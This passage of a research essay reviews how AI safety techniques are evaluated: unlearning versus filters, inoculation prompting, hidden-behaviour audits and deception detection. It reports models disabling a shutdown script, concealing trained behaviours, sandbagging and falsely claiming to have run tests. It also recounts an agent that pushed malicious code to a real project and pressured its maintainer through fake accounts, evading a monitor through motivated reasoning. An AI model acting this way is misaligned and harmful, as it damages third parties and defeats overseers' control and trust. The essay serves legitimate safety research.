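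For example, if every rude text in the training data is also angry, a probe for rudeness can score well by partly detecting anger. It will then make mistakes on texts that are rude but cheerful. A method that first identifies which concepts are present should not have this problem.

A nonlinear method can also recover concepts from fewer numbers. If a model has a million concepts and 100 are active at once, theory suggests that a nonlinear method needs about 920 numbers to recover them, while a linear one needs about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,000 numbers per layer, which would be enough for the nonlinear method but not the linear one.

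Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial activity with known concepts, and withheld some combinations from training. A method that searches for the best explanation of each input was right about 97% of the time on the withheld combinations when it was given the true direction of each concept. When it had to learn the directions, it beat the linear probe by 92% to 83% with up to 500 concepts, but did worse than the probe with many more. SAEs had no consistent advantage over the raw activity at any size, mainly because they had learned the wrong directions.

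In the artificial setting, linear probes can fail, the cause of failure is stated, and there is an independent check. It is less clear how often that cause arises in practice, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. On eight ordinary text datasets with Gemma-2-2B, the search method averaged 95.8%, the linear probe 95.6% and a standard SAE 94.6%. These scores are all so high that the datasets barely separate the methods, and the datasets do not test new combinations of concepts.

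Other recent papers also found that labels help and that the choice of datasets matters. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) also uses artificial activity with known features. Linear probes reached an F1 score of 0.974 on it, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a new kind of SAE that clearly beat existing SAEs on the datasets in SAEBench, a popular benchmark, but only marginally beat them on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. The smaller gain is the better guide to general use because it comes from the broader collection. Even so, high scores on such probing tasks are weak evidence of meaningful features, because Korznikov and colleagues also obtained them with partly random SAEs.

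### Unlearning against prompts and filters

Instead of fine-tuning a model to forget a topic, a developer could tell the model not to discuss it or put a filter in front of the model. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested these simpler alternatives, which they call guardrails, on three benchmarks.

In the first benchmark, a model must forget the Harry Potter books. A one-paragraph instruction halved the familiarity score of a small Llama model, but 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it more. The instruction also cut the model's accuracy on a common-sense test from 58% to 19%. Larger models followed the instruction better.

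The second, TOFU, contains questions about fictional authors, some of whom the model has to forget. A one-line instruction had no effect. A filter that searched for the authors' names blocked 92% to 100% of the questions about forgotten authors and none of the others. Almost every question contains a name, so even this very simple method could hardly fail on the benchmark.

The third, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Guessing scores 25%. Lower scores are better in the first two columns of this table, and higher scores are better in the last. RMU is a fine-tuning method from the paper that introduced WMDP.

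| Method | Biology | Chemistry | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 |
| Filter | 47.5 | 35.3 | 56.6 |
| Instruction | 48.7 | 39.0 | 46.1 |

RMU did far better on biology, but the filter did better on chemistry, where RMU had no effect. The filter preserved general knowledge almost as well as RMU, while the instruction did not. These results only partly support Thaker and colleagues' description of guardrails as comparable to fine-tuning.

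#### What would separate fine-tuning from a filter

Thaker and colleagues assume that users reach the model only through the developer's service and do not try to trick it. In that setting, users cannot tell whether the model has lost the information or a filter is withholding it. Thaker and colleagues therefore call for measures that can distinguish removing information from filtering it.

Beating a filter is uninformative in a setting where users have the weights. They can run the model without the filter, and this is true of every model that a developer releases for download. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) likewise notes that instructions leave the knowledge in the model. Even a fine-tuning method that hides the knowledge very poorly is almost guaranteed to beat a filter in this setting, so *b* is high. A useful test compares the technique with one that could also work in this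 setting, such as another method that changes what the model has learned.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared filtering training data with two versions of circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after training to disrupt a model's internal activity on harmful topics. The filtered models had 6.9 billion weights and were trained from scratch after texts on potentially dangerous biology were removed. The two approaches did about equally well when testers could only ask questions, but filtering did much better when testers could change the weights. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as existing safeguards added after training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles was enough to quickly undo circuit breaking, but it did not affect the filtered models.

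The difference fits the explanation the team gave beforehand, that retraining can bring back knowledge a safeguard has suppressed, but a model that never acquired the knowledge has to learn it from the beginning. The order reversed when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. The filtered models could use the passage, while circuit breaking largely prevented this. A developer who expects users to modify the model should therefore give more weight to the retraining result, and one whose model can search the web should give more weight to the result with the passage in the prompt. Data filtering also can't help a developer who has already finished training.

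Defences that look strong on fixed tests often fail against testers who adapt, as Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out for unlearning in *Position*.

A longer list of things to forget might also separate the methods, because it should be harder for a filter to handle. When Thaker and colleagues used a small Llama model as the filter on TOFU, the share of permitted questions that got past the filter and received correct answers fell from 75% with two forgotten authors to 10% with ten. But when they trained a simple classifier on top of the same model, the share stayed at 93% or higher, even with twenty authors. The failure came from one weak version of the filter, so beating it would have shown little. *ICCU* (2026) tests guardrails in a related setting, where requests to forget keep arriving and the system has to honour all of them.

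#### Checking that the knowledge is gone

A model that scores low on questions about a topic may still have the knowledge, because it may be refusing to answer or producing nonsense. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared 12 methods and found that models with the same multiple-choice score could differ greatly when they wrote their own answers.

Models can also answer some multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, close to the table's 47.5% for the filter and 48.7% for the instruction. They therefore removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, and used the remaining 868.

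Yoon and colleagues propose a stricter reference. If *D* is the training data and *F* the part to forget, they would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that produce nearly the same model as training from scratch on *D* without *F*. The comparison is between two distributions, because training involves chance:

distance(unlearned models, models retrained without *F*) ≤ τ

where τ is a tolerance that the researchers choose. A refusal can fail this test by being too thorough, because a model that never saw *F* might still give a partly correct answer.

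Yoon and colleagues give the example of a company that has to remove from its model mathematical solutions it used without permission. If the model refuses those problems but remains unusually good at similar ones, it still benefits from the data. A model retrained without the solutions would show how good it should be. TOFU includes such a reference, but several later papers left it out and measured only whether the model stopped giving the answers. Retraining a large model is often too expensive, and it is the wrong standard for some aims, such as making a chatbot decline certain questions, which don't require the model to resemble one that never saw the data.

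Unlearning has a further difficulty, which is that one method may remove more of the unwanted knowledge while another preserves more of the rest. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, adjusted for this by mixing the weights from before and after unlearning:

(1 − α) · original weights + α · unlearned weights

Wang and colleagues chose the largest α that kept the model's memory of other material close to its original level, then compared how much of the target material remained. On Llama-2-7B, with 10% of the TOFU data to forget, an older method, gradient difference, scored 0.10 and the newer NPO scored 0.37, where lower is better. Both retained the other material equally well. On a smaller model, NPO did better, at 0.35 against 0.49. Several older methods became competitive after tuning, and Wang and colleagues attribute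 some apparent progress to methods that had removed too much or too little.

Measures of unlearning also need testing. Wang and colleagues chose theirs because it ranked models most consistently before and after attempts to recover the forgotten material. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) has since included tests of such measures in a shared benchmark.

### When it is fair to exclude a rival

Researchers can make a setting separate a technique from a simpler alternative by forbidding the alternative. This is fair if the rule forbids only what the technique's intended users couldn't use either.

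The team behind *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* supervised a project that used such a rule. The aim was to control what a model learns when every training example contains an unwanted cue. For instance, a capable model might notice hints that it is in training and learn to behave differently when they are absent. The project's rule was that researchers had to stop the model learning the cue without changing the training data. After several failed ideas, they arrived at concept ablation. This method finds directions *U* in the model's activity that represent the unwanted concept and removes them during fine-tuning. If the directions are perpendicular and of length one, it replaces the activity *h* with

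*h* − *UU*ᵀ*h*

The model then cannot use the concept to fit the training examples, so it has less reason to learn it.

Without the rule, the first thing to try would be deleting the examples with the cue or adding some without it. Excluding these options is fair if every example contains a cue that nobody can remove, because then neither is possible. But if a dataset contains a few hundred bad examples that a filter could find, a win over plain fine-tuning would not show whether concept ablation is worth the effort.

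The rule also excludes inoculation prompting, a simple method that does not need clean data, because it changes the training text. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. Since the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, training has less effect on how the model behaves without it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that a single added instruction can be enough, and a second 2025 paper with the same title notes that the method is simpler than working with a model's internal activity. A developer who cannot remove a cue can still add an instruction, so the reason for the rule does not justify leaving this method out of the comparison.

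In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared concept ablation with inoculation prompting in nine cases they built, where the training data taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as answering in French and giving harmful advice. On average, concept ablation offered a worse trade-off between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. The uncertainty is large, and the paper proposes a rival method. For some cases, the researchers also chose the best of three inoculation prompts, but they list only one version of concept ablation.

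These cases are more informative than many earlier tests for two reasons. They measure the wanted trait, so a method cannot succeed by stopping all learning. They also require the wanted trait to carry over to new topics, as the unwanted one does, so a method cannot succeed by confining everything the model learns to the training topic.

#### A failure that researchers predicted

Riché and colleagues also built three of the nine cases around a known weakness of inoculation prompting, which works only if an instruction can bring out the unwanted trait. In the first, the trait was writing in a cipher the model did not know. In the second, it was hate speech, which the model refused to produce. The third used a model without instruction training, which followed prompts unreliably. The researchers confirmed that in all three cases the instructions failed to bring out the trait.

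The paper's own method does not need an instruction. The researchers train an adapter, a small set of added weights, to show the unwanted trait. They keep the adapter attached and unchanged while the model learns the main task, then remove it. The adapters were among the best methods in all three cases, and inoculation prompting was among the worst. Concept ablation did slightly better than inoculation prompting. Preventative steering, which pushes the model's internal activity towards the unwanted trait during training, succeeded in two of the three cases.

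These results are more useful than the average over all nine cases because the researchers stated the cause and checked that it was present. The average depends on how many cases of each kind they chose to include. A developer can try the instruction on a model first and consider an adapter if the trait does not appear.

### Trying the simplest methods first

Google DeepMind's team calls its approach "method minimalism". Researchers start with the simplest methods that might work, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, simple steering and probes. They develop something new only after those have failed and they have investigated why. Researchers who write a technique paper this way know why the simpler methods fail before they design the test.

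The team's main example is about models that resist shutdown. A model was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal when it learned that the machine would shut down before the work was finished. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This behavior could have been a sign of self-preservation, and the team might have looked for signs of that in the model's internal activity.

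The team read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as it worked. The problem seemed to be a conflict between two instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the team changed the prompt to state that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. This change tests the explanation without assuming that the written reasoning was accurate. The result does not rule out that the model had some preference for finishing its task, but it shows that a clear instruction was enough to override any such preference.

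This setting would have been a poor test of a more elaborate interpretability method. The method might have found the same conflict, and a paper could have called that a success even though reading the reasoning was enough to find it. A better setting appeared later, when the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The DeepMind team could not study the internal activity of these models because they are closed, so it could only speculate that models trained for programming treat the script as another puzzle.

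Simple methods can also work best when the usual remedy is impractical. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests because it had become good at recognising them. The usual remedy is more realistic tests, but these take a lot of work to produce because the model can recognise AI-written text. Anthropic researchers instead steered the model away from the idea that it was in a test, and misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did not beat it.

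The DeepMind team notes that the vector might itself contain something related to misalignment, and so cause the behaviour it seemed to reveal. The team doubts this, but because it is possible, the 8% alone is not enough to confirm that the steering worked as intended. A null control would help, such as a vector of the same strength that has nothing to do with tests.

A commenter on the post objects to method minimalism because important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and researchers can rarely say in advance what a discovery will be good for. The team accepts that some researchers should work this way, and it demands baselines mainly for papers that propose a method. Researchers who want to explain what a model learned in training can test their explanation by using it to predict the model's behavior, without having to beat another method.

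Searching for tasks on which simple methods fail also brings back a selection problem. If researchers try a prompt on 50 tasks and keep the five with the lowest scores, some of those scores will be low by chance. To correct for this, they can try again to improve the prompt, run it on fresh examples from the five tasks, and use the new scores as the baseline.

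## Stand-ins for failures that have not happened yet

Even a test setting that can distinguish effective techniques from ineffective ones only shows how well a technique works on a model that exists. Many safety techniques are meant for future models, such as one that hides its plans from its developers. Researchers have to test these techniques on a stand-in, then argue that success there would carry over to the failure they want to prevent.

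### The argument by analogy

The argument rests on three premises:

1. The stand-in shares some feature *F* with the feared failure.
2. The technique works on the stand-in because of *F*.
3. No other difference between the two would stop the technique from working.

Suppose the developers of the hypothetical lie detector want to catch a future model that lies about its plans. They test the detector on a current model they have trained to lie about the lowest price it would accept in a negotiation. The shared feature could be that both models internally represent the truth while writing something false.

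The developers can test only half of the first premise by experiment. They can ask the current model for its lowest price in a conversation where it has no reason to lie, and see whether it answers correctly. The other half, that a future model will also represent the truth while lying, is a forecast. It becomes more plausible if the feature persists across several generations of models.

The developers can check the second premise with a null control that removes the feature. For example, they could give the model a wrong figure for its own lowest price, so that it writes the same false statements in good faith. A detector that works because of the feature should not flag these statements. The premise did not hold in tests of methods for finding hidden triggers, which are inputs that set off a planted behaviour. Some methods did well by searching for simple triggers, because most of the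 planted ones were simple.

The third premise is the hardest to check because the possible differences are endless. The developers can vary the factors they think of, such as the model's size, how they trained it to lie, and whether it has information about the detector. They can also ask someone else to try to break the detector.

Suppose a reader gives the three premises probabilities of 80%, 70% and 50%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. All three then hold with a probability of 28%. If the technique would have a 10% chance of working anyway when the argument fails, its overall chance of working is

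0.28 + 0.72 × 0.10 = 35%

Raising the third premise from 50% to 70% would increase this to 45%, while making the first premise certain would increase it to only about 42%. Running the same test on more conversations makes the score more precise but doesn't make any of the premises more likely.

### Three kinds of stand-in

One kind of stand-in is an easier problem of the same form. Developers want to know whether a model trained to be honest on questions people can check will stay honest on questions nobody can check. To study this, researchers can train a model on questions a ten-year-old could answer and test it on questions that need a doctorate. They know the right answers to both sets, so they can measure how well the training carries over.

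Generalizing from school questions to doctoral ones may still differ from generalizing to questions beyond human knowledge. A method that also generalizes in many other ways, such as from one subject to another, is more likely to work on those questions than one tested only from easy to hard.

Researchers can also use real misbehaviour in current models, such as a coding agent that claims to have run tests when it has not. Because researchers did not plant this behaviour, it may resemble future failures that arise in the same way. But they have no record of what caused it, and clear examples may be hard to find.

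With model organisms, researchers know which behaviour they trained into the model and can produce as many examples as they need. They can also add features they expect only future models to have. However, the training may leave traces that a naturally occurring trait would not, and a technique may work by detecting those traces.

| Stand-in | What researchers know | Premise most in doubt |
|---|---|---|
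| Easier problem of the same form | The right answers | Third: the real problem may differ in kind |
| Real misbehaviour | The behaviour arose unplanned | First: it may not be the kind of failure it resembles |
| Model organism | Which behaviour they trained in | Second: the technique may detect traces of the training |

### Whether an example shows deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. The paper defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false to achieve some outcome. Without confidently labelled examples, nobody can measure how often a detector catches it.

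Smith and colleagues compare the problem to interpreting the behaviour of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, then plays in the garden. The dog may understand what its owner believes, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. An experimenter could have the owner act sceptical and see whether the dog changes its approach. If it keeps whining, it is more likely to be acting out of habit.

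Some AI examples have the same ambiguity. In one study, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, and penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, and the monitor did not catch this. The model may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may have learned a habit of writing harsher summaries for some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely in such a narrow task, but they would want further experiments to find out.

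Two other problems make it hard to label a model's answers as honest or deceptive. Researchers often get a model to deceive by having it play a fictional character, and it is unclear whether a model playing a liar intends to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what the model seems to believe, so a model that contradicts something it said in another conversation may be answering honestly based on new information.

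The paper considers several ways around these problems. Researchers could look for statements a model believes to be false, without having to establish a motive. They could take labels from the model's written reasoning, which Smith and colleagues consider sound for the models of 2025 but possibly not for later ones. They could also use model organisms, but researchers who train a model to produce false statements know only the behaviour they trained, not whether the model has a motive for it.

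A detector developed on simple cases may also work on complex ones, as has happened in many areas of machine learning. Smith and colleagues accept this possibility, but confirming it would require at least some convincing complex examples. Checking only whether a coding agent lied about its tests is easier, because a detector of known falsehoods would be enough.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise research on scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They all worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They compare scheming research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers collected such anecdotes without working out how often apt combinations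 would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

Summerfield and colleagues find a similar reliance on anecdotes in scheming research, along with missing controls, unclear theories and exaggerated interpretations. For example, one study found that models instructed to answer certain questions wrongly did worse than models instructed to answer correctly. The study presented this as evidence that models can deliberately underperform on safety tests, but one would also expect this result from models that follow instructions.

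Some experiments give a model conflicting goals, such as finishing a task and allowing a shutdown. One suggested control is to give the model an equally contradictory but harmless instruction, such as asking it to recommend one dessert while telling it that another is better. This tests whether resistance to shutdown is specific to the stand-in or an ordinary response to confusing instructions. If the model wavers just as much over the desserts, the shutdown scenario adds nothing to the result.

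The criticism applies to some studies more than others. Summerfield and colleagues accept, for instance, that OpenAI's o3 cheated at chess, since it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. They also write that the evidence needs to be better because scheming may be a real danger.

### Proxy tasks and the dispute over model organisms

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind starts a project with what it calls a North Star, an intermediate goal that would help make advanced AI safe. It then looks for a proxy task that researchers can measure on current models. For example, if the goal is to find hidden aims in future systems, the proxy task could be to plant an aim in a current model and see whether researchers who were not told about it can find it.

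A proxy is good if success on it would make the researchers believe they had made progress towards the goal. The team says its own earlier work on SAEs failed this test. For much of 2024, the team measured progress by how accurately SAEs reconstructed a model's activity with few features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how accurate a reconstruction had to be before it was useful. The team learned more from testing SAE probes on unfamiliar data, although the results were disappointing.

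A good proxy can stop being one if researchers optimise for it too hard. The team's example is a lie detector that looks for explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that lied without writing them down. The team therefore recommends regularly looking for ways a technique could do well on the proxy without achieving the goal.

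Critics of this approach worry that it rewards whatever raises a score, even if researchers learn nothing about how the model works. The team also accepts successful predictions as a proxy task, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving, but early exploratory work may not have produced any successful predictions yet.

The team distrusts model organisms for open-ended exploration because it considers them so artificial that researchers can easily spend their time on quirks that will not appear anywhere else. It prefers to explore settings such as misbehaviour in deployed models or records from a leading model's training. Projects on model organisms can still be valuable, but the team expects them to have an especially convincing goal and proxy task.

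A commenter on the team's post argued that artificial problems will often be more informative than current ones, because future models are likely to be expensive to test, aware of their situation and possibly scheming. The commenter said researchers should therefore build those features into the models they study. The commenter's example was prefilling, a low-effort method in which a tester writes the first few words of a model's answer, such as "My secret goal is", and lets the model continue. Prefilling may work now because models do not check for it, but a more capable model might detect that it did not write those words.

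Researchers could test this by training a model to expect prefilling, then comparing prefilling with methods that read the model's internal activity. The ranking might be the reverse of the ranking on ordinary models.

One of the post's authors and a commenter disagreed less than it first seemed. The author supported building a model organism to test a specific feature that researchers expect in future models, and objected mainly to exploring one in the hope of discovering something general. The commenter agreed that exploration works better on natural behaviour, but still wanted model organisms used in more of the work on new methods. The author preferred a real model wherever it offered a good proxy.

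A naturally occurring failure is the better test if the main doubt is whether a technique only detects traces of artificial training. If the main doubt is whether the technique will survive a particular change, such as a model that expects prefilling, researchers may have to build that change into the model they test.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, compared tools for finding hidden behaviour on 56 model organisms. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained in one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests. For each behaviour they made four versions, combining two ways of training it in with two ways of training the model not to confess:

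- Documents: the model learns from 40,000 invented texts that describe the behaviour.
- Conversations: the model learns from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- Weaker concealment: the model imitates answers that reveal nothing.
- Stronger concealment: the model also learns from confessions, as examples of what to avoid.

An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it ended each investigation with ten guesses. The agent succeeded if a judging model marked at least one guess as right.

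The three best tools used a helper model to write many varied inputs. In text completion, the model being investigated continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat and text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
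| Chat and prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and any of the three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Prefilling was a strong baseline only with the helper, when it raised the success rate by 16 points. Without the helper, it added nothing to ordinary chat. The agent often failed to use its tools, and never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. Steering models towards honesty did harm because they often admitted to faults they did not have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

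The effect of tools that work on a model's internal activity depended on how the researchers trained the model. The table gives the average effect of five such tools, including SAEs and steering, compared with chat alone.

| How the behaviour was trained in | Weaker concealment | Stronger concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | +0.9 points | −3.8 points |

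A team that had built only the models in the top left of the table could have reported that reading a model's internal activity helps to find hidden behaviour, but the other three groups would not have supported that conclusion. In the hardest group, trained on conversations with stronger concealment, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. With 14 models and 16 runs each, the standard error of such a difference is about four points even if the runs are independent, so none of those gains is distinguishable from chance.

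Part of the drop may come from tuning, because Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 models that all had the weaker concealment training. Their main example of SAEs helping is also one of these models, which was sceptical of AI regulation. SAEs raised the number of successful runs on it from one to eight out of 16, while prefilling with a helper succeeded in 15.

The results bear directly on the commenter's prediction about prefilling, because the concealment training used prefilled answers to draw out confessions and then taught the models not to confess. On models trained on conversations, the helper-assisted tools largely lost their advantage under the stronger version of this training, but the internal tools did not outperform them. The models learned to resist prefilling but may not have recognised it, and a model that understands what the tester is doing might respond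 differently.

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small, fairly legible part of a model, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than natural ones. The best prompting method, text completion with a helper, may also have had an artificial advantage. It succeeded in 87% of runs on document-trained models with weaker concealment, probably in part because those models had learned from texts much like the ones they had to continue. The researchers recommend testing tools on many kinds of model, since nobody knows which kind future systems will resemble.

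### When the model recognises the test

The third premise may not hold if a model behaves differently in tests, and adding more test questions cannot fix this. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 case described earlier, measured misalignment rose from 0% to about 8% when researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested.

Google DeepMind's post reports that several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it might be in a test, but did not lead to blackmail in the test scenarios. This makes the 8% harder to interpret, because a vector that stops the model from mentioning the test has not necessarily worked. Choosing the vector that produces the most misbehaviour would not solve the problem, because that vector might be causing the misbehaviour. The team recommends choosing vectors only by how well they suppress test awareness, without considering the misalignment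 rate. The 8% is best read as evidence that 0% was too low, rather than as an estimate of how the model would behave in real use.

More realistic tests avoid the risk that steering itself causes misbehaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They built scenarios that the models could not reliably distinguish from real use, and found no confirmed sabotage. This is more reassuring than finding no sabotage in a test that the models recognise as a test, though it covers only one kind of misbehaviour.

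By late 2026, it had become harder to prevent models from recognising tests of their alignment, which may lead them to behave better than they would in real use. Models also believed that the people and services they dealt with were simulated, and a model may behave worse when it thinks its victims are not real.

### A real incident turned into a test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an AISI test of models' hacking abilities that went wrong in July 2026. During the test, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had given them access to the open internet and turned off some of their safety filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people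 and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The model called the people it was targeting "personas". According to AISI (2026), the attack caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, turned this run into an experiment. During long tasks, models periodically write a summary of their work and continue from it. The AISI team produced such a summary for the point just before the model submitted the malicious code and replaced wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. It then added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test.

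The team let models continue from each version for up to 50 turns, while another model invented the replies from websites and tools. Separately, the team asked the tested models direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the task. Across ten models and 2,250 replays, the models completed, attempted or prepared further attacks in 42% of cases.

Given about four pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet given all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only three. An explicit prohibition is therefore a simple baseline for any technique against this behaviour to beat, although three attacks in 25 replays is still far too many for a system with internet access.

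These replays meet several of Summerfield and colleagues' demands. The team started from an unplanned event, counted how often the behaviour recurred, and varied one kind of information at a time. It also compared models. In the main comparison, every model except Claude Opus 5.5 often attacked in circumstances where its own answers indicated that an attack would harm real people. That result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, it found clear evidence of a mismatch between answers and behaviour in three models.

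The replays do not settle whether Mythos 5 was being deceptive. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave poor reasons for thinking the person was simulated, such as a file showing the use of AI coding tools, which many human programmers also use. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training for task completion produced it, though they do not know enough about Anthropic's training to confirm this. Smith and colleagues' labelling problem remains even here, because the model may have come to accept its own bad reasons.

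A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can do well on model organisms that write down a harmful plan and still miss a model that describes its victims as part of an exercise. Anthropic found that its own monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a similar incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

#### From one incident to a hundred scenarios

A single incident has many accidental features, so AISI also built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which a model could attack someone outside the task. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target. The last column gives the main reason, taken from each model's written reasoning, for not going through with an attack.

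| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
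| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it expected the attack to be difficult, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might go further. Opus 5.5 mostly cited the limits of the task or the harm. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of room for text before the test ended in 153 of its 200 runs.

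Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot be confident that better alignment explains the large fall from Mythos 5 to the later Anthropic models. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The later models did so much more often and were better at identifying the test's purpose when asked. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the change.

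In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were made up, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real people. AISI left the model out of its main analysis of the replays for this reason. The attacks still went beyond the model's assigned task, so they are evidence that it failed to respect limits, even if nobody could have been hurt.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to discount all misbehaviour by models that think they are in a simulation, because Mythos 5 claimed to be in one when its targets were real. Models also say such things outside tests. OpenAI found signs that a model thought it was in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal use.

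Mythos 5 is a more useful subject than Opus 5.5 for testing a new alignment technique, because its 60% attack rate leaves plenty of room for improvement and it rarely mentions that its alignment might be under test. Researchers should measure that awareness before and after applying the technique. If attacks fall from 60% to 10% while awareness stays at 2%, the technique has probably changed how the model behaves in such situations. If awareness rises to 80% as attacks fall, the technique may only have taught the model to recognise the test.

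The scenarios can vary the target, the tools and the story, but all are hacking challenges. A technique that works across all 100 scenarios may still fail for an agent that manages a company's accounts or conducts research. Järviniemi and colleagues make no claim about such settings, and testing the technique there would require stand-ins built from other failures.

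## Why weak comparisons persist and which norms might change that

Most of the remedies described so far require little effort. A researcher can improve a baseline's prompt in an afternoon, and a null control often takes no longer to train than the technique itself. Researchers who skip these steps probably do so because the extra work brings them little reward and can leave them without a publishable paper.

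### What researchers gain by leaving the baseline alone

Suppose the invented lie detector leads its baseline by six points a week before a conference deadline. Spending that week on the detector will probably widen the lead, while improving the baseline's prompt can only narrow it. If the lead disappears, the developers are left with a null result, which is harder to publish, so even honest developers have a reason to work on the detector. McGreivy and Hakim blame both good intentions and bad incentives for the weak baselines in their field. Researchers who hope to find uses for machine learning are less interested in reporting where it fails, and their careers depend on its being useful.

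Only parts of this argument are documented. The preference for positive results is best established in medicine, where 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results are published but only 48% of those with negative results, according to figures cited in *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence, but not proof, that a similar preference hides negative results in their field.

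The claim that nobody rewards critical work rests mostly on testimony. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues collect several cases in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025). In one, a researcher found that a paper had compared its new optimizer with a badly tuned baseline, but reported this only on Twitter and said that the field would not value a publication about it. In another, a published critique has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

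These examples are hand-picked, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes because systematic evidence is scarce. They also mention a counterexample, a 2021 paper that won an award after re-examining more than 16 prominent reinforcement learning publications and concluding that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their authors had claimed.

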